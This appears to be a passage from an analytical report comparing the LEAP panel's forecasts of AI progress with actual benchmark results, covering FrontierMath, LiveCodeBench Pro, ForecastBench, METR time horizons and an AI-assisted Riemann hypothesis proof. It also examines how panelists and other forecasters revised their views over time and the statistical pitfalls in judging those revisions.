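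The specialists could disagree about whether the condition on AI's contribution is met, because they have to judge what people would have managed without AI. The long history of failed attempts at the Riemann hypothesis makes it hard to argue that people were about to prove it themselves. But a specialist might still think that a person had the decisive idea and AI only filled in the details.

Timing may be a bigger obstacle. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, several panelists pointed out that at least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award of a prize. For the only prize awarded so far, the gap was more than seven years. If the institute that awards the prize makes no official statement before the award, that statement can't come before the end of 2028. A delay as long as the first one would push it past the 2030 deadline as well.

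FRI's rules require only a report that someone has found a solution, so the institute could satisfy them long before it pays anyone. The rules also don't specify whether the report must appear by the deadline. If the institute confirms in 2029 that the November 2026 proof is correct, FRI could reasonably decide that AI had helped solve the problem by the end of 2027, but it could also decide that no report was available by the deadline.

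The 2027 forecast could be one of the panel's worst or one of its best, depending on how FRI treats a late announcement. A forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81 if the answer is "yes" and 0.01 if it is "no".

The rules also make the low forecasts harder to interpret. Some panelists thought the Clay Institute's two-year wait made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible, whatever AI could do. A 10% forecast from one of them may reflect that wait more than doubts about AI.

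Even taken at face value, the median expert's 10% forecast was not necessarily a mistake. The proof does favour more confident forecasters, since someone who gave 50% thought it five times as likely as the median expert did. One proof could settle the question for all three dates, so the low forecasts for 2027 and 2030 amount to a single surprise.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

Wave 4 ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and included a question about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of these hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The top quarter of superforecasters forecast at least 60% by 2030.

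Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. The benchmark's problems change over time and later sets may be harder, but FRI stated that the question would resolve at 33% or higher.

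A reader replied that 33% meant five problems out of 15. The four best models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to those AI had already solved, and the reader argued that AI's overall ability had improved less than one would think from the headline score.

The reply is right that the test is very small. It has 15 problems, each worth almost seven percentage points, so the median expert was in effect predicting two correct answers in 2026 and five by 2030. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in 20 by luck. If five such models each took a separate test, the chance that at least one would do so is more than one in five. A single score of 33% is therefore weak evidence about how well AI handles hard programming problems in general.

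The comparison with three problems is less persuasive because pooling four models' answers gives AI four attempts at each problem, while GPT-5.2's score is for one model. Among single models, the best score rose from one problem to five.

More importantly, FRI asked experts to forecast the highest score, not general ability. When many models take a short test whose problems are replaced from time to time, the highest score will tend to exceed what any of the models would average over many such tests. A careful forecaster would have allowed for this and forecast more than 14%. The experts' forecast for 2026 was clearly too low, and AI has already reached their forecast for 2030. But part of the error may come from overlooking noise in the highest score, rather than from underestimating how fast AI would improve.

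### ForecastBench

In Wave 5, published on 23 February 2026, FRI asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that FRI also runs. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. At the time, superforecasters led the overall leaderboard. They also had a large lead on questions taken from prediction markets, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome.

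Each ForecastBench round has 250 "market" questions, which come from public forecasting sites, and 250 "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. By July 2026, the difference between superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time.

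The question was about AI beating the superforecasters, and FRI acknowledged that the results fit parity better than victory, so its announcement does not settle the question. But AI drew level about five months after FRI published forecasts that AI would beat the superforecasters in two, four and seven years. Unless progress stalls before AI pulls ahead, the experts' and the public's dates will prove too late, and the superforecasters' date probably will too.

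Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objected that FRI was comparing the latest AI systems with human forecasts that all dated from July 2024. The superforecasters had mostly worked alone, with little chance to revise, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. Good Judgment cites experiments in which teams consistently did better than individuals. It also points out that professional forecasters still beat AI by a wide margin in Metaculus's quarterly contests, where people and machines answer the same new questions.

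These are good reasons to doubt that AI can replace a team of superforecasters, but they are a weak defense of the panel's forecasts, because the frozen 2024 baseline was part of the question. Some superforecasters had mentioned the baseline as a reason to expect an early AI win. Others noted that new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one would eventually beat the human score by luck.

Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying the market prices that ForecastBench shows them. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had correlated almost perfectly with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of more than 400,000 forecasts from the benchmark, provides a way to test this. On the 100-point scale that ForecastBench uses for market questions, a forecaster who repeated the displayed prices would have scored 70.9 in August 2026. Copying the newer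 prices available on the day the forecasts were due would have raised that score to only 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

Copying market prices therefore does not fully explain Cassi's score. It may explain much of the other entrants' scores, since 442 of the 527 that Dominus tested did significantly worse than the prices they had seen. The superforecasters also saw the prices, which gave their score some help.

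Luck could explain why Cassi's system scored better than the superforecasters. ForecastBench compares forecasters who answered different questions by subtracting the market's squared error from each forecaster's, so lower scores are better. The average was −0.0173 for the superforecasters (95% interval −0.0354 to −0.0016) and −0.0220 for Cassi's system (−0.0403 to −0.0055), and the two intervals mostly overlap. The superforecasters' average is based on only 57 market questions, which 39 superforecasters answered once.

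After correcting for the number of entrants, Dominus found no forecaster that had demonstrably beaten the market. Dominus still considers it fair to test Cassi's system without that correction, because FRI had singled it out in advance. But FRI singled it out because it already topped the leaderboard, so the system still has the advantage of having been the luckiest of many entrants.

FRI planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, which would remove the two-year gap, at least until AI systems improve again. Good Judgment has already complained that another one-off round would also go out of date, and would prefer a continuing contest where people can revise their forecasts.

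### METR's time horizon

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, used a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the system can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours.

The median expert expected METR's time horizon for AI models to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That was above the public's forecast and about 20 minutes below the experts'. The measurement predates Claude Fable 5, so the end-of-year figure will probably exceed all three medians.

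FRI also asked when AI would manage tasks of eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' two answers imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December 2026 requires doubling about every seven months, while reaching eight hours in 2030 requires doubling only every two and a half to three years after that.

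The two medians may come from different people, so perhaps no one expert predicted both. A forecaster might also have good reasons to expect a slowdown. But if the time horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours in the second half of 2027. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 fits that pace much better than the experts' 2030, and the public's 2037 would require progress to almost stop.

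### How much the misses prove

If FRI uses the corrected problems, the experts' FrontierMath forecast of 75% for 2030 is already too low. The record on those problems has passed 75%, and because a record cannot fall, the error can only grow by 2030.

Forecasts that are too high usually take longer to prove wrong than forecasts that are too low. If an expert predicted 95% on FrontierMath by 2030 and progress stopped tomorrow, nobody could call the forecast wrong until the end of 2030. The misses so far will therefore mostly be forecasts that were too low, even if the panel overestimates just as often.

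Forecasts are tested most fairly after their deadlines, and by early December 2026 only the FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 had reached its deadline. The actual result was above the experts' median forecast but just inside the range they considered most likely. The 2026 forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon have deadlines at the end of December.

The five questions are also less independent than they look, because the same advances in AI drive all the results, as they did in the 2022 tournament. Epoch AI noted that scores on the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability.

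If five independent outcomes all landed above well-calibrated medians, that would be a one-in-32 coincidence. If the outcomes always moved together, the chance would be one in two. For cases in between, statisticians use a rough formula for the number of independent tests that *n* correlated ones are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the average correlation between the outcomes. With an illustrative correlation of 0.7, five questions are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. The panel has therefore faced closer to one or two independent tests of whether it underestimates AI than five.

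Epoch AI found that the AI Digest survey's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the results, so underestimates were not inevitable. On FrontierMath, that survey's median forecast was 40%, while LEAP's median expert forecast 31% for the same date. The AI Digest's respondents answered about six months earlier than LEAP's, but some of them had already seen o3's announced score of 24%, while LEAP's panelists saw the 19% from Epoch's own tests. That may account for some of the nine-point gap. The rest probably reflects who chose to answer the AI Digest's survey.

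The table gives the median forecasts and the latest results for all five questions. "SF" stands for superforecasters.

| Question | Level at the time | Median forecasts | Latest result | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 (Wave 1) | 19% | End of 2025, 2027 and 2030: experts 31%, 55%, 75%; public 27%, 38%, 50%; SF similar to experts | 40.7% at the end of 2025; at least 87% on the corrected problems | First deadline passed; others open |
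| AI helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (Wave 2) | None solved with AI | End of 2027, 2030 and 2040: experts 10%, 20%, 60%; other groups similar | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Depends on a report from the Clay Institute |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (Wave 4) | About 7% (1 of 15) | Experts 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% (5 of 15) | Open |
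| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench (Wave 5) | SF ahead | SF 2028; experts 2030; public 2033 | Likely parity, July 2026 | Open |
| Longest METR 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 (Wave 8) | 1.5 hours | Experts 3.4 hours; SF 3.5; public 3 | At least 3 hours 6 minutes (May 2026) | Due at the end of December |
| METR 80% time horizon reaches eight hours (Wave 8) | 1.5 hours | SF 2028; experts 2030; public 2037 | At least 3 hours 6 minutes (May 2026) | Open |

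## What changed when the same people were asked again

In April and May 2026 (Wave 8), FRI again asked the panel how much AI will change society by 2040, a question the panel had first answered about nine months earlier, in Wave 1. On average, experts and superforecasters raised their forecasts, while the public's forecasts barely changed. The question wasn't about benchmarks, so the answers aren't evidence of whether the panel's benchmark forecasts improved.

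### The Technological Richter Scale

Both times, panelists divided 100% probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Zvi, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes Silver's explanation that the scale is logarithmic, like the Richter scale for earthquakes. Each level therefore has several times the impact of the level below.

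The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average probabilities that panelists gave to the top three levels in Wave 8. The bottom row is the remaining probability.

| Level | Meaning | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
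| 7 or lower | At most a technology of the decade | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |

Such a forecast can be summarized by its mean, which is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. For the experts, the top three levels contribute 8 × 0.35 + 9 × 0.24 + 10 × 0.11, or 6.06. If the remaining 30% of the probability averages level 6.7, it adds 2.0, and the mean is about 8.1.

Very different forecasts can have the same mean. Suppose Dev is certain that AI will reach level 8, while Elena gives level 6 and level 10 a 50% chance each. Both forecasts have a mean of 8, but only Elena thinks AI may transform the planet.

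Because the scale is logarithmic, a small change in the mean level can reflect a substantial change of opinion about extreme outcomes. If each level means ten times the impact of the one below, as each whole step on the Richter scale means ten times the shaking, the experts' 11% for level 10 would account for about four-fifths of the impact they expect. Moving five percentage points from level 8 to level 10 would then raise the mean level by only 0.1 but the expected impact by more than a third. These figures are only illustrative, since social impact has no unit of measurement.

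### A small rise and many larger moves

In all, 264 experts and superforecasters answered the question both times. The public's figures also compare the two waves:

| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most people's answers changed little. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. If these percentages describe the 264 matched panelists, about 40 people raised their forecasts that much and about 29 lowered them that much.

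A change of more than one level could take someone from thinking AI will matter about as much as credit cards to thinking it will matter more than electricity. A few dozen people changed their forecasts by that much, but they moved in opposite directions, so their changes mostly cancelled out. If their typical change was 1.5 levels, together they raised the average by about 0.06. The average across all 264 people rose by about 0.24, so roughly three-quarters of the rise came from people who changed their forecasts by one level or less.

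FRI also looked at each person's modal forecast, the level they gave the highest probability. Among the matched experts, the share whose modal forecast was "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in the first wave, at 38%, to "technology of the century" by Wave 8, at 43%.

These shifts look larger than the change in the means, but a tiny revision can change a modal forecast. A panelist who gives 36% to level 7 and 34% to level 8 has a modal forecast of level 7. If they move two percentage points from level 7 to level 8, their modal forecast becomes level 8, but their mean rises by only 0.02. Some of the experts who newly favoured level 8 may also have moved down from level 9 or 10.

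### Noise, regression to the mean and drop-out

People whose opinions haven't changed still give somewhat different numbers when they answer the same question months later. The most direct way to measure this noise would be to repeat the question within a few days, before any news could affect the answers.

FRI's summary gives no margin of error for the means, but the share of large moves allows a rough estimate. If individual changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.9 levels, about 26% of them will exceed one level. Only 60 superforecasters joined the panel, so at most 60 of the 264 people are superforecasters and at least 204 are experts. The standard error of the average change is then about 0.9 / √204, or 0.06 levels, for experts and about 0.12 for superforecasters. Both rises are more than three times their standard error, so random noise is unlikely to explain either.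 Even if the standard deviation were 1.3, both would be more than twice their standard error.

The large moves alone would be much weaker evidence. If 69 people each tossed a coin to decide whether to move up or down, they would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 29 almost a quarter of the time.

Averaging only removes noise that differs from person to person. If many panelists answered soon after the same exciting announcement, the whole group's forecasts could rise for a few weeks and then fall back. With only two rounds, nobody can tell a temporary rise from a lasting one, but a third round would help.

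Regression to the mean is a related problem. Someone whose first answer was unusually high or low, partly by accident, will probably give a more ordinary answer the second time. This could explain many of the large changes in both directions, but it can't easily explain why a whole group's average rose, because the falls among high answers offset the rises among low ones.

A low starting point was not enough to produce a large rise. The public started lowest and rose least, so its gap with the experts grew from 0.68 levels to 0.81. The superforecasters also started below the experts but rose further than they did, so the gap between those two groups halved from 0.36 levels to 0.17.

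Regression to the mean would be a serious problem if FRI sorted panelists by their first answers. Those with the lowest initial forecasts would tend to raise them even if they had learned nothing, and readers could easily mistake this for sceptics changing their minds.

Drop-out could still distort the result, even though FRI compared only people who answered both times. At most 399 experts and superforecasters answered the first survey, so the matched group includes at least two-thirds of them and leaves out at most 135. To cancel out the matched group's average rise of a quarter of a level, those 135 people would have had to lower their forecasts by almost half a level on average, which is possible but unlikely. More plausibly, people who follow AI closely are both more likely to stay on the panel and more likely to raise their forecasts. In that case the rise is real, but somewhat larger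 than it would have been with everyone included.

### Whether other experts would have answered differently

Matching holds the group constant, but it doesn't make its members typical of experts in general. A separate survey of economists and AI experts helps check how typical they are. It ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026, and LEAP's panelists answered a shortened version between 9 February and 2 March. Both groups gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and the table shows the medians for slow and rapid.

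| Group | Slow, separate survey | Slow, LEAP | Rapid, separate survey | Rapid, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39.9% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| AI experts | 30% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| All experts | 30% | 23.7% | 10% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 40.5% | 26% | 10% | 15% |
| Public | 30% | 28% | 19% | 20% |

LEAP's experts gave rapid progress twice the probability that experts in a separate survey did. The mix of professions can't explain the whole difference. Economists made up only 23% of LEAP's experts, compared with 57% in the other survey, but LEAP's economists also gave rapid progress twice the probability that the other survey's economists did.

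The comparison between the two surveys' AI experts is less clear, because LEAP's figure leaves out computer scientists, whom the table's source counts separately. The computer scientists' median for rapid progress was 15%, the same as the AI experts' median in the other survey.

Timing may also have contributed to the difference. All of LEAP's panelists answered in the last few weeks of the other survey or just after it, so they had seen AI developments that some of the other respondents hadn't. This might explain why even the superforecasters differed, although both surveys recruited them for the same kind of skill. The public's forecasts for rapid progress were almost identical in the two surveys, perhaps because recent AI news had less effect on the public, which also changed its answers least on the Richter scale question. But the two surveys may simply have recruited experts with different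 views.

The disagreement was mostly about the speed of AI progress, not its economic effects. In both surveys, the median economist expected annual economic growth of 2.5% in 2030. Assuming rapid progress, the other survey's economists expected 3.3% and LEAP's expected 3.0%.

The change from 7.86 to 8.06 on the Richter scale question is therefore more trustworthy than either number on its own. A different set of experts might have started at 7.5 or 8.2. This is also why it matters that FRI surveyed the same people again. If FRI had recruited new economists for the second survey, a difference in recruitment could have doubled or halved the median probability of rapid progress without anyone changing their mind.

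LEAP's February medians were 24% for slow progress, 50% for moderate and 20% for rapid, close to the Wave 1 averages of 28%, 49% and 23%. The similarity is weak evidence that the experts' opinions about the speed of progress stayed the same, because the Wave 1 figures were forecasts of a vote rather than probabilities, they were averages rather than medians, and some of the respondents were different.

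### Earlier surveys of AI researchers

The closest precedent is the 2019 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues. Its forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 14 years later than in the earlier survey, though its dates for many smaller milestones were earlier.

This shows that asking AI researchers again doesn't automatically produce more optimistic forecasts. The same study found shifts in both directions, so a change in the answer to one question is a poor guide to how the answers to others would change. For example, researchers can become more confident about the next few steps while becoming less confident about the final goal.

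Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys that Grace and colleagues compared, the forecast date for machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. In the same surveys, the forecast date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, according to Sarma and colleagues. Full automation requires AI to replace people as well as be capable of their work.

A single year of news hardly seems enough to justify moving one date by 13 years and a closely related one by 48. Most respondents probably have no settled view about such distant events. Sarma and colleagues also report that presenting the same definition differently can shift the expected date by 10 to 15 years. Using the same wording each year keeps that effect out of the comparison, but the sensitivity suggests that people are not firmly committed to these forecasts.

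The 2022 and 2023 surveys had far more respondents than LEAP, so random noise affects their averages less. But LEAP's increase of 0.20 levels is easier to interpret than the shifts of 13 and 48 years between those surveys, because LEAP asked the same people both times.

### Social impact is not a benchmark score

A panelist might raise their forecast of AI's social impact without changing their benchmark forecasts, perhaps because they now expect companies to adopt existing systems faster or governments to regulate them less. Another might greatly raise their forecasts for mathematics and programming tests and still expect slow adoption to limit AI's effects before 2040.

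The experts' other answers in Wave 8 suggest that they distinguished capability from impact. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercially available AI system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

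The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if they did, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. Yet the average expert gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. The comparison is rough because it mixes medians with an average, but it suggests that some experts expect AI to matter as much as agriculture without first matching professionals at almost everything.

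To show whether the panel's forecasts became more accurate, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) would have to repeat a question whose answer can be checked, such as one about a benchmark. Through Wave 10, which closed on 7 July 2026, it had not reported repeating any benchmark question. Wave 9 covered subjects such as global catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models, according to FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Wave 10 covered health, wealth and life satisfaction.

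One question in LEAP's Wave 10 resembled an earlier one. In February, the panel's median expert expected annual economic growth of 5% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert in Wave 10 also expected 5% under rapid progress, but for advanced economies as a group. The agreement is reassuring about the consistency of the panel's economic forecasts, but it doesn't show whether panelists had learned from the benchmark results.

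The FrontierMath question from Wave 1 would be a much better test. Panelists have already given forecasts for the end of 2027 and the end of 2030, and have since seen scores far above what most of them expected. Asking the same people about the same dates again would show how much each person's forecast had changed. FRI would have to specify whether the question covers the original problems or the corrected ones, since a higher forecast might otherwise reflect the corrections rather than a new view of AI.

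The best evidence so far about individual benchmark forecasts is one panelist's own account. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined LEAP in August 2025, reviewed several forecasts and found that the early ones were mostly too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes a forecast that AI would reach 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026. That was well above the panel's average, but by Todd's figures AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

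Todd did better on METR's time horizon. Todd forecast six hours for the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine, while the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. In October, Todd considered the six-hour forecast on track. Todd attributes the improvement to correcting two mistakes by the end of 2025, one of which was expecting progress to fall between the old trend and a faster one that began in 2024.

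Todd may have learned from experience, or the second question may have been easier. The two forecasts concern different benchmarks, and the first covered a little over a year, while the second covered only the last eight months of 2026. Todd also chose to publish his review, and panelists whose forecasts got worse may be less inclined to publish theirs.

Several forecasts of AI's abilities in Todd's account were much too low, but Todd correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. A panelist could therefore learn from 2025 and 2026 to expect much higher benchmark scores and still have little reason to change a forecast about society in 2040.

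## Forecasts before and after new model releases

LEAP surveys its panelists about once a month, and AI companies release major models almost as often. The survey results don't show how experts react to each release, because FRI has not asked the same capability question before and after one. METR published a measurement while Wave 8 was still open, which provides a partial exception. The most useful other evidence comes from a few forecasters outside the panel's reports who publish dated revisions to their forecasts and explain their reasons.

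### The calendar

The table lists LEAP's waves up to July 2026 alongside the main releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with one or two subjects from each wave.

| Period | LEAP waves | Main releases |
|---|---|---|
| June to mid-August 2025 | Wave 1: FrontierMath, AI's social impact | GPT-5 (7 August) |
| Mid-August to early November 2025 | Wave 2 (18 August to 15 September): Millennium Prize Problems; Wave 3: AI in schools | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) |
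| Mid-November to December 2025 | Wave 4 (20 November to 20 December): LiveCodeBench Pro | Gemini 3 (18 November), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) |
| January to mid-April 2026 | Waves 5 to 7, including ForecastBench (results published 23 February) and economic growth (9 February to 2 March) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February), GPT-5.4 (March), Claude Mythos preview (April) |
| Mid-April to mid-May 2026 | Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May): METR's time horizon, AI's social impact again | – |
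| From mid-May 2026 | Wave 9: cybercrime; Wave 10 (16 June to 7 July): health and wealth | Claude Fable 5 |

No benchmark appears twice in the middle column. The panel forecast FrontierMath scores around the time of GPT-5 and LiveCodeBench Pro scores around the time of GPT-5.2. Because these are different benchmarks, comparing the forecasts can't show what panelists learned between the two releases.

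Both waves included the question about social impact, but seven of the releases in the table came in the nine months between them, along with other events. It is therefore impossible to tell how much each model contributed to the small rise in the experts' answers.

A wave also stays open long enough for new models to come out during it. Gemini 3 came out two days before Wave 4 opened, Claude Opus 4.5 four days after it opened and GPT-5.2 nine days before it closed. The median expert forecast of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro is therefore probably based on answers from some experts who had tried GPT-5.2 and others who had never heard of it.

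### What a fair comparison would need

To measure a release's effect on forecasts, FRI would have to ask the same question shortly before and after the release, and separate that effect from the effect of other news.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could study how a model release changes forecasts without knowing the release date in advance. It could randomly assign half the panel to answer in the first ten days of every wave and the other half in the last ten. Whenever a major model came out in between, the two halves would differ only by chance and by what they had seen before answering. Asking everyone twice would require fewer people, but panelists might stick to their first answer to seem consistent, or change it because they assume FRI expects them to.

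Other news is harder to deal with. One approach is to add a question that the new model shouldn't affect. Suppose forecasts for a programming benchmark rise by eight points after a release, while forecasts for a test of household robots rise by three. The three points probably reflect a general change of mood, which would mean the model accounts for about five of the eight. This works only if the change of mood affects both forecasts equally.

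The benchmark also needs room for scores to rise, and fewer benchmarks now have it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Even a perfect comparison might find no effect, because forecasters already account for the releases they expect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress and is 90% sure that the next model will pass a certain test. If a pass would raise the forecast to 10.5%, a failure would have to lower it to 5.5%, because the two results, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10%. A model that performs as expected therefore barely changes the forecast, even if it is impressive.

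METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how particular test results would change their forecasts. One forecast was the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median expert would put that chance at 20.5% and the median superforecaster at 18%. Both groups thought their forecasts would change little if AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many already expected AI to master that benchmark by 2027.

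Hypothetical questions like these isolate the effect of the test result, since nothing else changes. But they record only how panelists think they would react. A panelist who expects to give little weight to a high RE-Bench score may react differently when a model achieves one.

### The Mythos measurement during Wave 8

Wave 8 came closest to a natural experiment because METR posted its result for the Mythos preview on 8 May 2026, three days before the wave closed. The result, 3 hours and 6 minutes, was about twice the record that panelists had seen when the wave opened.

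If people who answered in the last three days gave higher forecasts than those who answered earlier, the measurement might explain the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the wave reports a single median for each group and doesn't compare early answers with late ones.

Such a comparison would need care, because the record can only rise or stay the same. Someone who would have forecast 2.5 hours in April had to forecast at least 3.1 after 8 May, so late answers would be higher even if views of AI's future progress hadn't changed. The public's median was three hours, so at least half of the public gave a central forecast that METR's result had already exceeded by the time the wave closed. Those people either answered before 8 May or hadn't noticed the news.

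The wave's other METR question, about when AI would complete eight-hour tasks, would be a better test. The Mythos result didn't rule out any of the likely answers, so a difference between early and late respondents would be more likely to reflect a change of opinion.

Late respondents may differ from early ones anyway. Some are busy, perhaps because they have demanding jobs at AI companies. Others may wait on purpose, since prizes go to accurate forecasts and a later answer can use more information. A panelist who checks METR's website every week might have given a high forecast on any date. FRI could partly correct for this by checking its records to see whether the people who answered late in Wave 8 had already given higher forecasts than others in Wave 1.

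There may also be too few late answers to detect a difference. Suppose 250 experts replied, 25 of them in the last three days, and individual forecasts had a standard deviation of two hours. The standard error of the difference between the early and late averages would be about 25 minutes, so only a gap of about 50 minutes or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

Anthropic had announced the Mythos preview before the wave opened. Panelists who had read about it in April knew that METR would test a strong model, and some had probably raised their forecasts already. Comparing forecasts from before and after 8 May would therefore measure how panelists responded to METR's result, but would miss any earlier response to the model itself.

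### A revision after GPT-5

On 20 August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research responded to GPT-5, 13 days after its release, by revising several forecasts towards slower progress. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt had started the year with a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and lowered it to about 15%. The chance for the start of 2033 fell from around 50% to 45%.

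METR's time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer term. OpenAI's o3 might have accounted for most of this speedup. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that companies would make a much larger jump by August, such as a model that could complete eight-hour tasks 50% of the time, but none did.

Greenblatt also argued that automating all AI research by 2029 would probably require AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and gave AI about a 25% chance of reaching that milestone. Time horizons would have to double every 96 days to reach it in time, but Greenblatt expected them to double about every 170 days. It would then probably take well over a year to go from month-long test tasks to automating all research engineering, and longer still to automate the rest of AI research.

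One reader asked whether this conclusion relied too heavily on one model. OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, in which case its performance would be weak evidence of what the company could build.

The reader had a point, because the near-term part of Greenblatt's revision underestimated progress. Greenblatt's figures imply that the best time horizon at 80% reliability was then between 20 and 26 minutes. To reach the Mythos preview's 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 2026, it had to double every 80 to 90 days, faster than the pace Greenblatt had considered unlikely. This calculation is rough, since METR revised its set of tasks in the meantime and one exceptional model can distort a short trend. It also doesn't show whether the forecasts for 2029 and 2033 are right. But anyone who followed Greenblatt in lowering their benchmark forecasts after GPT-5 would have made them less accurate.

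By spring 2026, a commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), evidently Greenblatt, seemed to another reader to expect faster progress than they had at the start of 2025. The commenter had just corrected an earlier summary of their own views after thinking them through, and wrote, "My views aren't that stable on reflection", a kind of noise that repeated surveys also pick up.

### Three revisions by the AI Futures Project

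The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year. Its main milestone for most of 2026 was the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Three of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, published the median dates in this table. The last row is inferred from a forecast of a more demanding milestone.

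| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Main new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – | Faster growth in METR's time horizon; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | How much AI speeds up programmers; company revenue |
| November 2026 | 2027 or earlier | 2027 or earlier | 2027 or earlier | METR's investigation of Anthropic |

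The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in support of the April revision. Kokotajlo's estimate of how long time horizons take to double fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive.

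In a simple calculation, going from a time horizon of 1.5 hours to three years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, takes about 12 doublings, and going to one year takes 10.4. The three-year target was therefore 66 months away at Kokotajlo's old pace, and the one-year target was 42 months away at the new pace. Lowering the target accounts for between a quarter and a third of that 24-month difference. The group's full model is more complicated and moved Kokotajlo's median by only about a year and a half, but part of that shift also came from a personal impression of one model. That part wouldn't appear in a benchmark forecast, because Kokotajlo could lower the target without expecting higher scores on any date.

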